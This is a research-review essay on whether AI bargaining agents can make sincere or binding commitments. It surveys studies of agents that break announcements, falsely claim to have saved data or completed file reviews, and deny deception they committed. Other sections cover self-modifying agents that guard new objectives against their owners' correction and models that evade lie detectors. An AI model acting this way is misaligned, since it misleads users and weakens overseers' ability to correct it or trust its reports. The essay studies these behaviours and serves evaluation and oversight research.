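These rates are weak evidence of how often agents lie in ordinary use. The researchers told the agents to maximise their payoffs and asked separately what they would do and what they would say, which comes close to suggesting that the two might differ. The written plans may also not match the process inside the model that produced the action. But experience did affect how often the agents made false announcements. All the Claude agents broke their announcements in the first round of the diners game, and only 6% did so in the second. They kept ordering the expensive dish but mostly stopped saying that they wouldn't.

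*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to suggest the opposite. Nine models broke 56.6% of announcements in single-round versions of the same games. Another model read the reasoning behind 20,428 of these breaks and found that most of the nine models usually did not acknowledge going back on their word. However, the researchers had written the announcements and told each model that it had made them, so the announcements were not lies by the models. The researchers also asked for only brief reasoning, and a model may have considered its announcement without mentioning it.

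### Promises with nothing behind them

An agent can also make false claims about its own actions, including promises it has no plan to break. Tang and colleagues, whose chatbots promised reminders they could not send, distinguish several kinds. A promise is empty if nothing in the agent's tools or schedule could carry it out. It is unanchored if a suitable tool exists but the agent does not call it when making the promise. A false action claim reports something as done when the agent has made no tool call that would do it.

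When four small open-weight models had no tools and no description of their limits, 37.2% of their replies contained an empty promise and 8.7% a false action claim, for a total failure rate of 45.9%. Human reviewers thought some of these replies were honest refusals or questions. Counting every such disagreement in the models' favour lowers the rate to 31.5%.

If the models made these promises because they did not know their limits, telling them should reduce the failures. The researchers added four sentences to the prompt, saying among other things that the assistant could not act between messages. The failure rate fell to 25.0%, so missing information seems to explain a little under half of the failures. In the rest, the model promised something that its prompt ruled out. These promises would count as knowing falsehoods if we judge what a model knows by the information in the conversation,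 but that standard suits competent models. A small model may not connect "you cannot act between messages" with "I will remind you tomorrow."

Even when the models had a tool for saving information to memory, 10.4% of replies said that a preference "has been saved" when the model had saved nothing. Llama 3.1 8B called the tool in 62.8% of its replies and made this false claim in 2.0%. The other three models each called it in fewer than 20% of their replies and made the false claim more often, in 10.9% to 15.7%.

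GPT-6.1 Sol, which rarely failed even without tools, made no false action claims in any of its 5,860 replies. However, it was also the judge, so it graded its own replies. Even if these results are right, they come from short exchanges in which an honest answer takes one sentence.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit, and compared the models' reports with logs of what they had read. Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 52.8% of those runs they still claimed a complete review. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model from the developer of GPT-6.1 Sol, claimed a complete review in 34 of its 59 incomplete runs. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false reports, so the rates for everyday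 work may be lower.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If these false claims were mostly honest mistakes, we would expect more of them from agents that had almost finished. But the agents may have written that the review was complete because reports on finished work usually include such a line, not because they checked their logs and decided to lie.

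### "I have locked my instructions"

Tang and colleagues did not test agents' claims to be bound, but these could plausibly fail in the same ways. Suppose a bargaining agent tells a seller, "I have locked my instructions at $16,000." If it made no tool call that would lock them, it has made a false action claim. If it instead promises to lock them before the next meeting but never uses the tool it has for doing so, its promise is unanchored.

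A promise to lock the instructions is empty if the program has no lock. An agent that can edit its identity file might write "this file is now locked" at the top, but it could still edit the file as before. The agent might also promise that its owner will reject any later change. Tang and colleagues treat a promise on someone else's behalf as empty unless the agent can pass on the request, and even then the owner could refuse.

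Tang and colleagues count a promise as anchored if the agent calls a suitable tool, and do not check the details of the call. Finding a call in the log would therefore not settle the matter, because the agent could lock the wrong file, or lock the right one and keep the means to unlock it.

False claims about locks may also be harder to correct than false claims about reminders. A user notices the next day that a reminder hasn't come, but a seller who believes in the lock and lowers her price never finds out whether it existed. Judging by the reminder experiment, a developer could prevent some of these claims, but not all, by telling the agent plainly that it can rewrite its instructions at any time.

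### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

The result that looks most like self-deception comes from *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Two agents bid for a client's job. Each knew its own costs and abilities, but the client knew only what the bidders said. In one scenario, the client had $5,000 and 14 days to get an online shop built. A junior developer would do it for $3,500 but needed 21 days. A senior developer needed 10 days but charged at least $6,500. Either bidder could appear to meet the client's terms by lying about one number.

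After bidding, an agent learned whether it had won, reflected on its strategy and rewrote its own instructions. The researchers let some agents revise freely. They advised others not to lie, because being caught would ruin their reputation, and told a third group to win at all costs and treat ethics as secondary. They then compared the agents' assessments of their own honesty with assessments by GPT-4o, which could see the private profiles.

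Agents that had revised freely, or had been advised to be honest when revising, acknowledged every deception that GPT-4o had found. Among agents told to win at all costs, Gemini 2.5 Pro acknowledged only 67% and Qwen3-Max 70%. Ying and colleagues suggest that these agents denied their dishonesty to resolve a conflict between winning and their safety training.

This does not clearly support Trivers's prediction that competition favours self-deception, because the agents that revised freely faced the same competition. After free revision, Gemini's bids contained deception in 82% of turns, and it still acknowledged all of it. Competition was enough to make agents deceive the client, but their recognition of the deception fell only when the researchers also told them to deceive. The agents also revised their instructions only once, so the experiment cannot show whether self-deception would spread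 because it wins more bids.

The sample was small, with ten scenarios run three times each. If the researchers scored one assessment per run and every run involved deception, Gemini acknowledged it in 20 of the 30 runs and Qwen in 21. Errors by the judge, GPT-4o, probably do not explain such a large drop, since it agreed closely with two human experts about which turns were deceptive.

The agents may, however, have understood "deception" differently from the judge. Their basic instructions in these runs allowed them to misrepresent themselves, and some described this in milder terms. In one reflection, Kimi K2 admitted giving misleading information but called it "bluffing," a standard practice in bargaining. An agent that reasons this way could deny having deceived anyone while knowing which of its statements were untrue. Ying and colleagues do not print the question they asked, so it is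 hard to judge how far its wording allowed such an answer.

Alternatively, the agents may have misreported what they knew. An agent told to win at all costs may keep hiding its lies when asked about them. Models' accounts of themselves are unreliable even without such instructions. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), researchers showed each model two answers it had written to the same question, one of them deceptive, without telling it that it had written them. The models mostly said they would not give the deceptive answer.

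There is also some reason to doubt that rewritten instructions change a model's beliefs this much. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted models to play historical figures such as Darwin. The models asserted what people of the time believed, but measurements of their internal activity showed little change in what they represented as true. Slocum and colleagues did find that prompted falsehoods could look true on some internal measures, but their prompts argued for a particular claim. Advice to win at all costs is more like a role, since it gives a junior developer no reason to think the job takes 14 days.

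### Telling false belief from denial

An experiment could separate these explanations by following the junior developer after it has promised the client 14 days and denied deceiving anyone, while its private profile still lists 21. Researchers would also need a comparison agent whose profile lists 14, to see how a bidder behaves when it sincerely believes the shorter figure.

| Test | If it only rejects the word "deception" | If it is hiding what it knows | If it believes its own claim |
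|---|---|---|---|
| Ask how long the job will take and what it told the client | Says 21 days and 14 days | May say 14 days for both | Says 14 days for both |
| Ask again after bidding ends, rewarding only accuracy | Says 21 days and 14 days | Says 21 days and 14 days | Says 14 days for both |
| Have it schedule the work, with a penalty for finishing late | Allows 21 days | Allows 21 days | Allows 14 days |
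| Compare its internal activity with the comparison agent's | Differs | Differs | Looks similar |

The researchers should keep the agent's revised instructions in place when they reward accuracy. If they deleted the instructions and the agent then said 21 days, they could not tell whether it had stopped lying or had lost a false belief that the instructions had produced.

Sturgeon and colleagues adapted the tests of belief depth to their historical characters. After light training on a role, Llama 3.3 70B defended the character's false beliefs against a challenge only 14.2% of the time, compared with 62.3% after more thorough training. A bidder that repeated its claim but dropped it at the first challenge and never relied on it when planning probably would not believe it in any useful sense.

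Comparing the agents' internal activity would require a model whose parameters are public, which rules out Gemini. Hollinsworth and colleagues have shown that internal activity can distinguish a lying denial from an identical honest one. If the developer's activity resembled the comparison agent's, that would support the conclusion that the developer believed its false claim, but only alongside the other tests, because a measure trained on ordinary lies might miss an unusual one.

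Researchers could adapt the design to claims of commitment. They would give a buying agent instructions that allow it to spend $20,000 on a house, let it tell sellers that it cannot pay more than $16,000, and have it revise its own instructions after each negotiation. They would then send it a seller who insisted on $18,000. An agent that was hiding its real limit would pay, while one that had come to believe it could not spend more than $16,000 would refuse.

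## Whether the change lasts: second edits, copies and rewritten objectives

An agent that can write "never pay more than $16,000" into its own instructions can usually also delete the line. If it would delete it as soon as a seller insisted on $18,000, the seller would lose nothing by insisting. Whether the change lasts depends on who can reverse it and whether any of them would want to once the seller refuses $16,000.

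### What it takes to undo an edit

An agent that can edit its own instructions can remove a rule by deleting the line, without needing a copy of the earlier file. It can delete a false memory just as easily, but it would first have to suspect that the memory was false.

Implanting a belief in a model's parameters is much harder than removing it. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents to implant a false fact, but anyone who kept the original parameters could undo that training by reloading them. Destroying the originals would not prevent this if the model is public, since the owner could download another copy.

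An agent's objective is whatever it uses to rank outcomes. In theoretical work this is a utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a score. A language-model agent has no such formula to edit. Its objective comes from both its training and its instructions, so the objective is as easy to reverse as the parameters or instructions that produce it.

| What changed | Who can change it back | What may survive from before | What would prompt a reversal |
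|---|---|---|---|
| A rule in the instructions | The agent or its user | Nothing needs to survive | An offer that the rule forbids |
| A false memory | The agent or its user | Logs and messages that contradict it | Evidence that it is false |
| A belief in the parameters | Whoever chooses which model the agent runs on | The original parameters | Evidence, or an owner tired of losing sales |
| An objective | Whoever controls the instructions or training behind it | A record of the old objective | An owner's change of mind, but rarely the agent's own |

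### A rule, a belief and an objective

Suppose an agent cares only about money and has written itself a rule against paying more than $16,000. If the seller insists on $18,000, the agent can gain $2,000 by deleting the rule and paying. It has reason to do so because its objective has not changed.

Suppose instead that the agent has made itself believe in the $5,000 bet. It sees nothing to gain from deleting its note about the bet, because it would expect to owe the money either way. But it has a reason to check whether the bet exists, and the seller has a reason to help.

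Suppose an agent has instead changed its objective, so that it now counts any payment above $16,000 as an extra $5,000 loss. It knows that there is no bet, that it used to care only about money, and that it could restore its old objective. But if it did, it would pay $18,000, which it now regards as a $3,000 loss, so it keeps the new objective and walks away. Like an angry buyer, it has no false belief for the seller to correct.

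The wording of the new objective affects whether the change lasts. If the agent minds paying more than $16,000 only while a certain clause is in its files, it can delete the clause and pay without regret.

### Which agents would rewrite their objectives

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models agents that choose both an action in the world and their next utility function at every step. It compares three ways such an agent might judge its future.

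A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Its best plan is to adopt a function that gives every situation the top score. In one example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it permanently set its utility to 1, after which it has no reason to win.

An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present utility function but predicts that it will keep acting as it does now, whatever it changes about itself. It is therefore indifferent to modifying itself and might damage itself by accident.

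A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how a changed version of itself would act. The chess program would predict that a permanently satisfied successor would win fewer games, so it would leave its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, all its later versions will act optimally by its original utility function, at least in the situations they reach. It might rewrite itself to run faster, but not in a way that would make it achieve less by that function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a definite improvement. The later proof also covers agents that modify themselves when they expect to do equally well either way.

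A hedonistic buyer could not keep a threat for long, because it could always make itself delighted to pay $18,000. A realistic buyer with an objective of refusing would keep that objective and try to stop its owner from changing it back, even if he had set the wrong limit. If the objective would otherwise drift as the buyer learned, the buyer would want to stop learning in that way. But the theorem seems to imply that a realistic agent that started out caring only about money would never adopt the objective of refusing.

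In their proof, Everitt and colleagues assume that what an agent observes next may depend on its actions in the world, but not on its changes to itself. They call this mainly a technical assumption, and it is reasonable for a chess program whose opponent cannot see its code. It does not hold in bargaining if the seller can see the agent's objective, because her reply, which the agent observes, may then depend on that objective.

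The change can then leave the agent better off by its old objective, under the same conditions as believing one's own threat. If the seller would otherwise insist on $18,000, the agent gains on average only if she notices the change and drops to $16,000 more than half the time. The proof assumes she would insist on $18,000 either way, so the change could not help the agent and could cost it $2,000.

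### Changing more than once

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) examines this exception. It quotes Omohundro, whose work otherwise argues that AI systems will preserve their goals. He suggested in 2008 that an agent might change its utility function to value revenge, even when taking revenge would leave it worse off, and reveal this to an opponent, who might then decide not to attack.

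Miller and colleagues argue that changing its utility function is sometimes part of an agent's best behaviour, because others respond to the change. The seller, for example, lowers her price because of what the agent would do at $18,000. This is their answer to the objection that if the changed agent's behaviour does better by the old utility function, the agent could apparently behave that way without changing anything.

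But an agent that has changed itself once may do so again. Miller and colleagues imagine one AI system whose only goal is paperclips and another whose only goal is thumbtacks. To trust each other, they adopt a shared objective that gives equal weight to both. A powerful third system, whose objective favors thumbtacks and opposes paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt that objective too. Both agree, because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip under their shared objective. The first system has voluntarily changed its objective twice, and each change was an improvement by the objective it had at the time, but it now works against its original goal.

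To avoid this, it could have included in its first change a strong aversion to any later change that would leave it worse off by its original objective. This safeguard would not make a threat last. When a seller insists on $18,000, a buyer's agent would do better by its original objective if it changed back, so the safeguard would permit the change, and only the agent's new dislike of paying that much would prevent it.

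Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could also make its change temporary by hiding a program near its code that later restores its old objective. The changed agent would not want this, so it would spend resources searching for such a program, and might not trust its own memory of never having written one. Other parties would have the same suspicion, so a seller who is convinced that the agent now hates paying $18,000 may still doubt that the change will last.

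An agent that can change itself again also has less to lose by breaking a promise. It could publicly rewrite itself to be honest from then on, and so might regain trust more easily than a person would. Others therefore have less reason to rely on its reputation.

### Why an agent might not want an altered successor

An agent that retrains itself may not get the successor it wanted. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because a more capable successor with different goals would threaten the original system for the same reasons it would threaten people.

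Copying the goal may not solve the problem. In one of Salib's examples, the designers of a system reward it for making paper clips, but it learns to value bending metal. It uses the same reward to train a successor, which discovers that casting clips is faster and learns to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but the original regards it as a failure because it hardly bends any metal. To pass on its actual values, the original would have to find them among billions of parameters, which Salib says nobody knows how to do.

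Even an exact copy of a system may become its rival. If a system wants to maximise the amount of metal that it bends itself, its copy will want to maximise its own bending, and the two will compete for metal. Salib expects such goals to be common, because developers usually reward a system only for what it does itself.

Salib writes about gains in ability, but the argument also applies to an agent that trains itself to be stubborn. The agent aims for a successor that will refuse $18,000 for one house. It might get one that refuses reasonable prices from everybody, or that no longer tries to get a house. If the successor is a realistic agent in Everitt's sense, it will also resist correction. A changed objective is hard to reverse, which makes a threat more believable but also makes a mistake more damaging.

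The argument is weaker when the change is small and temporary. An agent could keep its original parameters, train a stubborn copy for a single sale, test it on imaginary sellers and delete it afterwards. The copy would have little chance to become a rival. But if the original can delete the copy, it can probably also overrule it.

### An owner who can overrule the negotiator

Suppose the original agent holds the money and sends a copy that it has trained to believe in the $5,000 bet. The copy is sincere, resists every argument and walks away when the seller insists on $18,000. The original does not share the copy's belief, so it is still free to pay, and the next morning it contacts the seller and pays $18,000.

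A seller who expects this has less reason to give in. Suppose she would sell for as little as $15,000. Accepting the copy's offer of $16,000 gains her $1,000. If she holds out, the original will come back with probability r and pay $18,000, for a gain of $3,000. Holding out is better on average if r is greater than one third, however firmly the copy believes in its bet.

In his essay on bargaining, Schelling described two ways that sending an agent can strengthen a bargainer's position. The bargainer can give the agent instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, and let the other side see this. For example, a messenger can carry a final offer when the sender is too far away to send new orders before time runs out. The bargainer can also use an agent with its own reasons to be firm. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures,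 because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

Irreversible instructions to a messenger commit the sender, even if the messenger believes nothing about the offer he carries. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes this kind of agent as a device that commits the player who sent it. If the sender can recall the messenger or send another, however, the messenger's conviction commits only the messenger. A seller needs to predict what the person or system with the money will do after the messenger has walked away.

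If the owner has given up this power, somebody else may still hold it. The seller could bribe the third party in Schelling's example to release the buyer from his bet, and she could likewise approach anyone who has the password to an agent's instructions. Schelling discussed a similar weakness in a scheme for two firms that can trade only with each other. One firm sells a third party the right to royalties so high that the firm can afford to trade only if it gets the entire profit. But the third party collects nothing unless the firms trade, so the other firm can refuse to trade until the third party gives up the royalties. Schelling imagined institutions that would specialise in buying such royalties and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. A company that held the passwords for thousands of bargaining agents might also refuse every request to unlock one, to protect its reputation.

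### When the seller cannot see the instructions

Suppose the seller knows that the buyer has sent an agent but cannot see the agent's instructions. If she will ask for $18,000 whatever the instructions are, the buyer does best to let the agent accept. She can work this out, so she asks for $18,000. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that hidden contracts with agents cannot serve as commitments, provided everyone knows that the person hiring and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract solves the usual problems of employing an agent.

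Katz adds that these conditions typically do not hold in practice, and that terms written for other purposes may then also commit the agent. For example, an owner might cap his agent's spending at $16,000 because he worries that fraudsters will trick it. A seller who knows that owners commonly do this has some reason to believe there is a cap, even though she cannot see it.

Sometimes the decision to hire an agent is itself informative. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which a proposer with $6 to divide offers a responder either $1 or $5. The responder can hire a delegate under one of two contracts. A "tough" contract pays the delegate only for rejecting $1 or accepting $5, while a "weak" one pays only for accepting. The proposer sees whether the responder has hired a delegate, but not which contract the delegate has.

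If she offers $1, she keeps $5 when the contract is weak and gets nothing when it is tough. If she offers $5, she is sure of $1. She should therefore offer $5 if she thinks the chance of a tough contract is above 80%. Koçkesen and Ok argue that she has good reason to think so, because a responder could have had $1 without hiring anyone and would be wasting his money if he paid for a weak delegate.

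This reasoning depends on the delegate costing something. An owner can send a copy of a software agent for almost nothing, perhaps only to save time, so a seller can infer little about the agent's instructions from the fact that it was sent. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that nobody can renegotiate the contract once bargaining has begun, but the owner of a software agent can often send it new instructions during a conversation.

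### Promises to oneself

A single agent that commits itself and later wants to be released resembles a person struggling with a bad habit. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, traces how Schelling came to study such struggles. Schelling served on a National Academy of Sciences committee on substance abuse from 1976, and applied the tactics he had studied in conflicts between nations to the problem of self-control. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, describes people who behave as if two selves took turns in command. One self puts the alarm clock across the room so that the other cannot turn it off from bed.

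A promise seems a poor way for one self to bind the other, because the person who receives a promise can always release the person who made it. A woman who promises herself never to smoke has both made and received the promise, so she can release herself whenever she wants a cigarette. Schelling notes that the result is the same in law, which requires a promise to be made to somebody else.

She might reply that she made the promise to the self who wanted to quit, who is not there at midnight to release her. But if the woman at midnight is a different self, she did not make the promise, and it is unclear why she should keep it. If she is the same self, she can release herself from it. Either way, the promise binds her only if she cares about keeping it, as Kavka's people who take pride in such promises do. Such pride works like a changed objective, because at midnight it still gives her a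 reason to keep the promise.

People who don't trust themselves this far often turn to helpers. Schelling discusses a man who, while sober, asks his friends to stop him from driving drunk and to ignore him if he later changes his mind. They usually do as he asked, because they will have to explain themselves to him when he is sober the next day. The law offers less help, since an institution that locks someone up at his own request has to release him if he later asks to leave.

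A friend who helps a bargainer has less reason to stand firm than one who keeps a drunk man's keys, since the drunk man will be grateful in the morning. Suppose a buyer gives a friend his money and tells him never to release more than $16,000. The seller insists on $18,000, and the buyer asks for the rest. If the friend refuses, the buyer loses the house and won't be grateful. He gave the order only to make the seller give in, and since she hasn't, his earlier self would also rather pay. The friend therefore has no reason to refuse on his behalf, unless other sellers will hear about the sale. Schelling points out that enforcing a vow requires somebody with an interest in enforcing it.

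Locks that work on people may also fail on software. Schelling mentions the philosopher Jon Elster's proposal that typically only one of the two selves plans ahead, while the other thinks about the present. The alarm clock works partly because a sleepy person does not plan how to get around it. The later version of a software agent runs on the same model as the earlier one, so it can plan just as well. It may also be able to read the earlier version's notes on how the lock works.

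Delay can work even if the later self is just as capable. Schelling observes that compulsory waiting periods protect people from an impulsive self that takes control long enough to act but not long enough to outlast the wait. A program could delay any change to an agent's spending limit by a week. That would bind the agent if another buyer was going to take the house on Friday, but a patient seller would wait out the week.

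Schelling also worried about people who bind themselves and then have good reason to change their minds. A man who has arranged to forfeit money if he smokes may learn that he is terminally ill and might as well smoke. A buyer whose own house burns down may need the new one at almost any price, and he could lose it if his agent's lock makes no allowance for emergencies. But an allowance would give the agent a reason to look for an emergency whenever a seller refuses, and give the seller a reason to suggest one.

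## What a counterpart can check in an artificial agent

A seller can only watch and listen to a human buyer. If the buyer sends an artificial agent instead, the seller may be able to read its instructions, measure the activity inside its model, inspect its code or receive a signed report of the software it runs. Some of these checks help her judge whether the agent believes it cannot pay more than $16,000, and others whether it would really refuse to pay $18,000.

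| Check | What it can establish | Does it bear on sincerity? | Does it bear on binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the agent | Whether its answers fit together | A little | No |
| Reading its prompt or memory | What the agent has been told | Yes | Only if the model follows the text and nobody changes it |
| Reading its internal states | Whether it seems to take its own claim as true | Yes | Not directly |
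| Inspecting its code | What the code would do | No | Yes, if this code controls the payment |
| Attestation | Which software is running | No | Only if the seller also knows what that software does |

### Tests for lying

The seller can easily question the agent, but it can lie in its answers as easily as in its first claim. She may catch a contradiction, for example if the agent says its limit is $16,000 and later asks about a loan for $19,000. A lie detector would test whether the agent believes what it says.

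In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared four lie detectors. One was a language model that read the reasoning the tested model wrote before answering. Another used the probabilities the tested model gave to "yes" and "no" when asked follow-up questions. The other two were probes of the tested model's internal activity. All four worked fairly well on models prompted to lie, and they tended to work better on more capable models.

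The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something. One had learned that its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender when she asked. On models like this, the median balanced accuracy of the three detectors that did not read the model's reasoning fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 to between 0.50 and 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5. The detector that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had picked models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

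Testing a detector is difficult because researchers must already know what the model believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green may be lying, may have come to believe it, or may only have learned to produce the words. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A seller would have the same trouble knowing what an agent trained to state a limit believes.

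Better lie detectors would help the seller less than she might hope. Suppose the ten buyers from the earlier example send agents. One agent is really bound, three sincerely believe they are bound but would pay $18,000, and six are bluffing. If a detector recognises lies and honest statements equally well, its accuracy determines how much the seller learns when an agent passes.

| Detector's accuracy | Chance that an agent that passes is bound |
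|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.65 | 14% |
| 0.82 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 25% |

A test for lying can at best show that an agent believes its claim. The seller can use that result to predict what the agent will do only if the belief itself would make the agent refuse, as a firm belief that the $5,000 bet exists would.

A lie test can also lead a seller to underestimate how firm an agent's limit is. Suppose the owner has capped the agent's payments at $16,000 without telling it. The agent believes it can spend $20,000 but bluffs that $16,000 is its limit. A detector that tracked the agent's beliefs perfectly would expose the bluff, and a seller who then held out for $18,000 would lose the sale.

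In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks drew on Trivers to argue that self-deception would defeat honesty checks in general, because a system can report its beliefs accurately and still mislead people if those beliefs are false.

### Reading the instructions, or running a copy

If the seller reads the agent's prompt and finds that it allows $20,000, she has probably caught a bluff. If she finds "never pay more than $16,000", she has some evidence of what the agent believes, but the model may not follow the instruction, and the agent or its owner may rewrite it after she refuses. The buyer may also have shown her a different file from the one the agent uses.

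The seller would learn more from a working copy of the agent, because she could refuse its offer and see what it does. If she insists on $18,000 in 100 trial negotiations and the copy never pays, she can be about 95% confident that it would pay less than 3% of the time. These trials give her direct evidence of whether the agent is bound to its offer, whatever it believes. But she still needs to know that the same version will make the real decision and that it treats a trial like a real negotiation. The buyer may also be reluctant to hand over files that reveal how much he wants the house.

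### Programs that commit by being visible

Written instructions would bind the buyer if a mechanism he could not overrule used them to determine his decision. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies such games, in which players submit computer programs to act for them and each program can read the other before acting.

His main example is a prisoner's dilemma that the players play only once. With typical payoffs, a player gets:

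| | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| By cooperating | 3 | 0 |
| By defecting | 5 | 1 |

In the ordinary game both players defect and get 1. Now suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the deviating player gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

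The program compares two texts and acts on the result, so belief plays no part. Its author may want to defect after seeing the other program, but by then it is too late. The visible program is the commitment, and it works in a game where Heller and Winter found that false beliefs about an opponent make no difference.

The result holds only if the players agree on a programming language, every program reaches a decision, and a computer runs exactly what the players submitted. The last condition commits the players to their programs, just as an irrevocable bet commits Schelling's buyer.

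Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can produce any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. In the house example, either side can block the sale, so this minimum is zero for both, and any price from $16,000 to $20,000 could result from an equilibrium. Visible programs therefore let both sides commit but do not determine the price.

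### Programs that simulate or prove

Requiring identical text makes cooperation fragile. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that if two people write slightly different versions of Tennenholtz's program, the programs will defect against each other.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that responds to what its opponent does, not to how the opponent's code is written. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, but the chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average, when one of them cooperates outright. Each program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate. An opponent that always defects gets cooperation only 5% of the time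 and an average payoff of 1.2, compared with the 3 it would get by cooperating.

This method may never finish with three players, because each simulation can start two more. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

Programs can also look for proofs about each other. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a trusting program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, and a suspicious one that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Surprisingly, if the programs can search through long enough proofs, two trusting programs defect against each other and two suspicious ones cooperate. A trusting program limited to proofs of 10 characters,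 however, cooperates even with an opponent that always defects, because the proof of defection is too long.

A seller could read every line of an agent's code and still predict its behaviour wrongly. Cooper and colleagues note that if the code runs a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything about its output.

### Language models as readers

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, the top three ignored it and played at random. Language models have made reading an opponent's code more practical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was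 right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84.2% when they scrambled every name in the code.

Newer models may well do better, but working out how a strategy treats a friendly opponent is easier than working out what an agent does after the seller refuses its offer, which is what she needs to know.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs to play against each other. Agents told to use deception sometimes wrote programs designed mainly to mislead the opponent, but they did not earn much more than their opponents. After each stage, each agent saw the other's program and could submit a new one of its own. A program therefore bound the agent that wrote it for only one stage, and an opponent who had read it could not be sure of facing it again.

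Glass gave each of nine players a strategy written in ordinary prose instead of code. The players took turns deciding whether to share a sum equally with another player or keep it all. For each decision, Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and applied the decider's. The winning player shared only with players that would share with it. The player that always kept everything came last, because only the player that always shared would share with it. Two other models applied the same strategies and agreed with Claude on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions.

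A sentence in one of these strategies binds the player, because the model derives the decision from the text and the player cannot depart from it later. The same sentence in a bargaining agent's identity file binds the agent less, since the agent may ignore or delete it. Glass's game also tests promises to share more directly than threats like the buyer's, because the recipient cannot refuse anything.

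### Attestation

Tennenholtz assumed that the computer runs the programs the players submitted. Remote attestation lets someone check this from a distance. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A program runs in a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. When the program loads, the system computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the code does. When the program replies to a request, the system signs a document containing this hash and a hash of the request and reply. The recipient checks the signature and compares the program's hash with one computed from the public code.

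The signed document alone does not show whether the agent's commitment is sincere or binding. The seller also needs the matching code and has to understand what it does. Jin and colleagues used attestation to prove that a public safety filter had checked an agent's reply, without revealing the agent. They stress that this does not prove the agent is safe, because the filter can make mistakes.

A buyer could use the same design for a spending cap. The public program would control his money and reject any payment above $16,000. The seller could verify the cap without seeing the agent's prompt or knowing what the agent believed. But attestation shows only what ran when the agent replied, so the buyer must also be unable to replace the program or withdraw the money after she refuses.

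The technology is affordable. Jin and colleagues ran OpenClaw agents on Amazon's servers. The protection increased response times by about a third, and the machine cost 19 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as a small ordinary one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that on graphics chips the slowdown was less than 7% for a small Llama model and almost zero for a larger one.

A bigger limitation is what the report covers. On Nvidia's Blackwell systems, it covers the software loaded at launch, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). It would not by itself reveal a memory that the agent wrote an hour later. Many agents also use a model that runs on another company's servers. *VET Your Agent* (2025) finds that none of the main ways of proving what ran is enough for such agents, although trusted hardware suits agents that run an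 open model locally. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, can show that a particular model produced an output. But they slow the model by several orders of magnitude, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*.

Companies already use trusted hardware for AI, largely to protect users' data. Google Cloud, for example, uses Intel and Nvidia hardware to host part of Apple's private AI service. Checks between agents from different organisations are less developed. Nguyen and Husain's *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) examined several open-source tools in October 2026 and found none that let one organisation check what another's agent was running.

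In one system, an agent's organisation records the agent's approved model, tools and a hash of its prompt, and the recipient compares these with a report of what the agent is running now. In a simulation without hardware measurement, the system stopped every attempt to use a swapped model or an edited prompt. Without any defences, none of the attempts with swapped models failed, and only 27% of those with edited prompts did.

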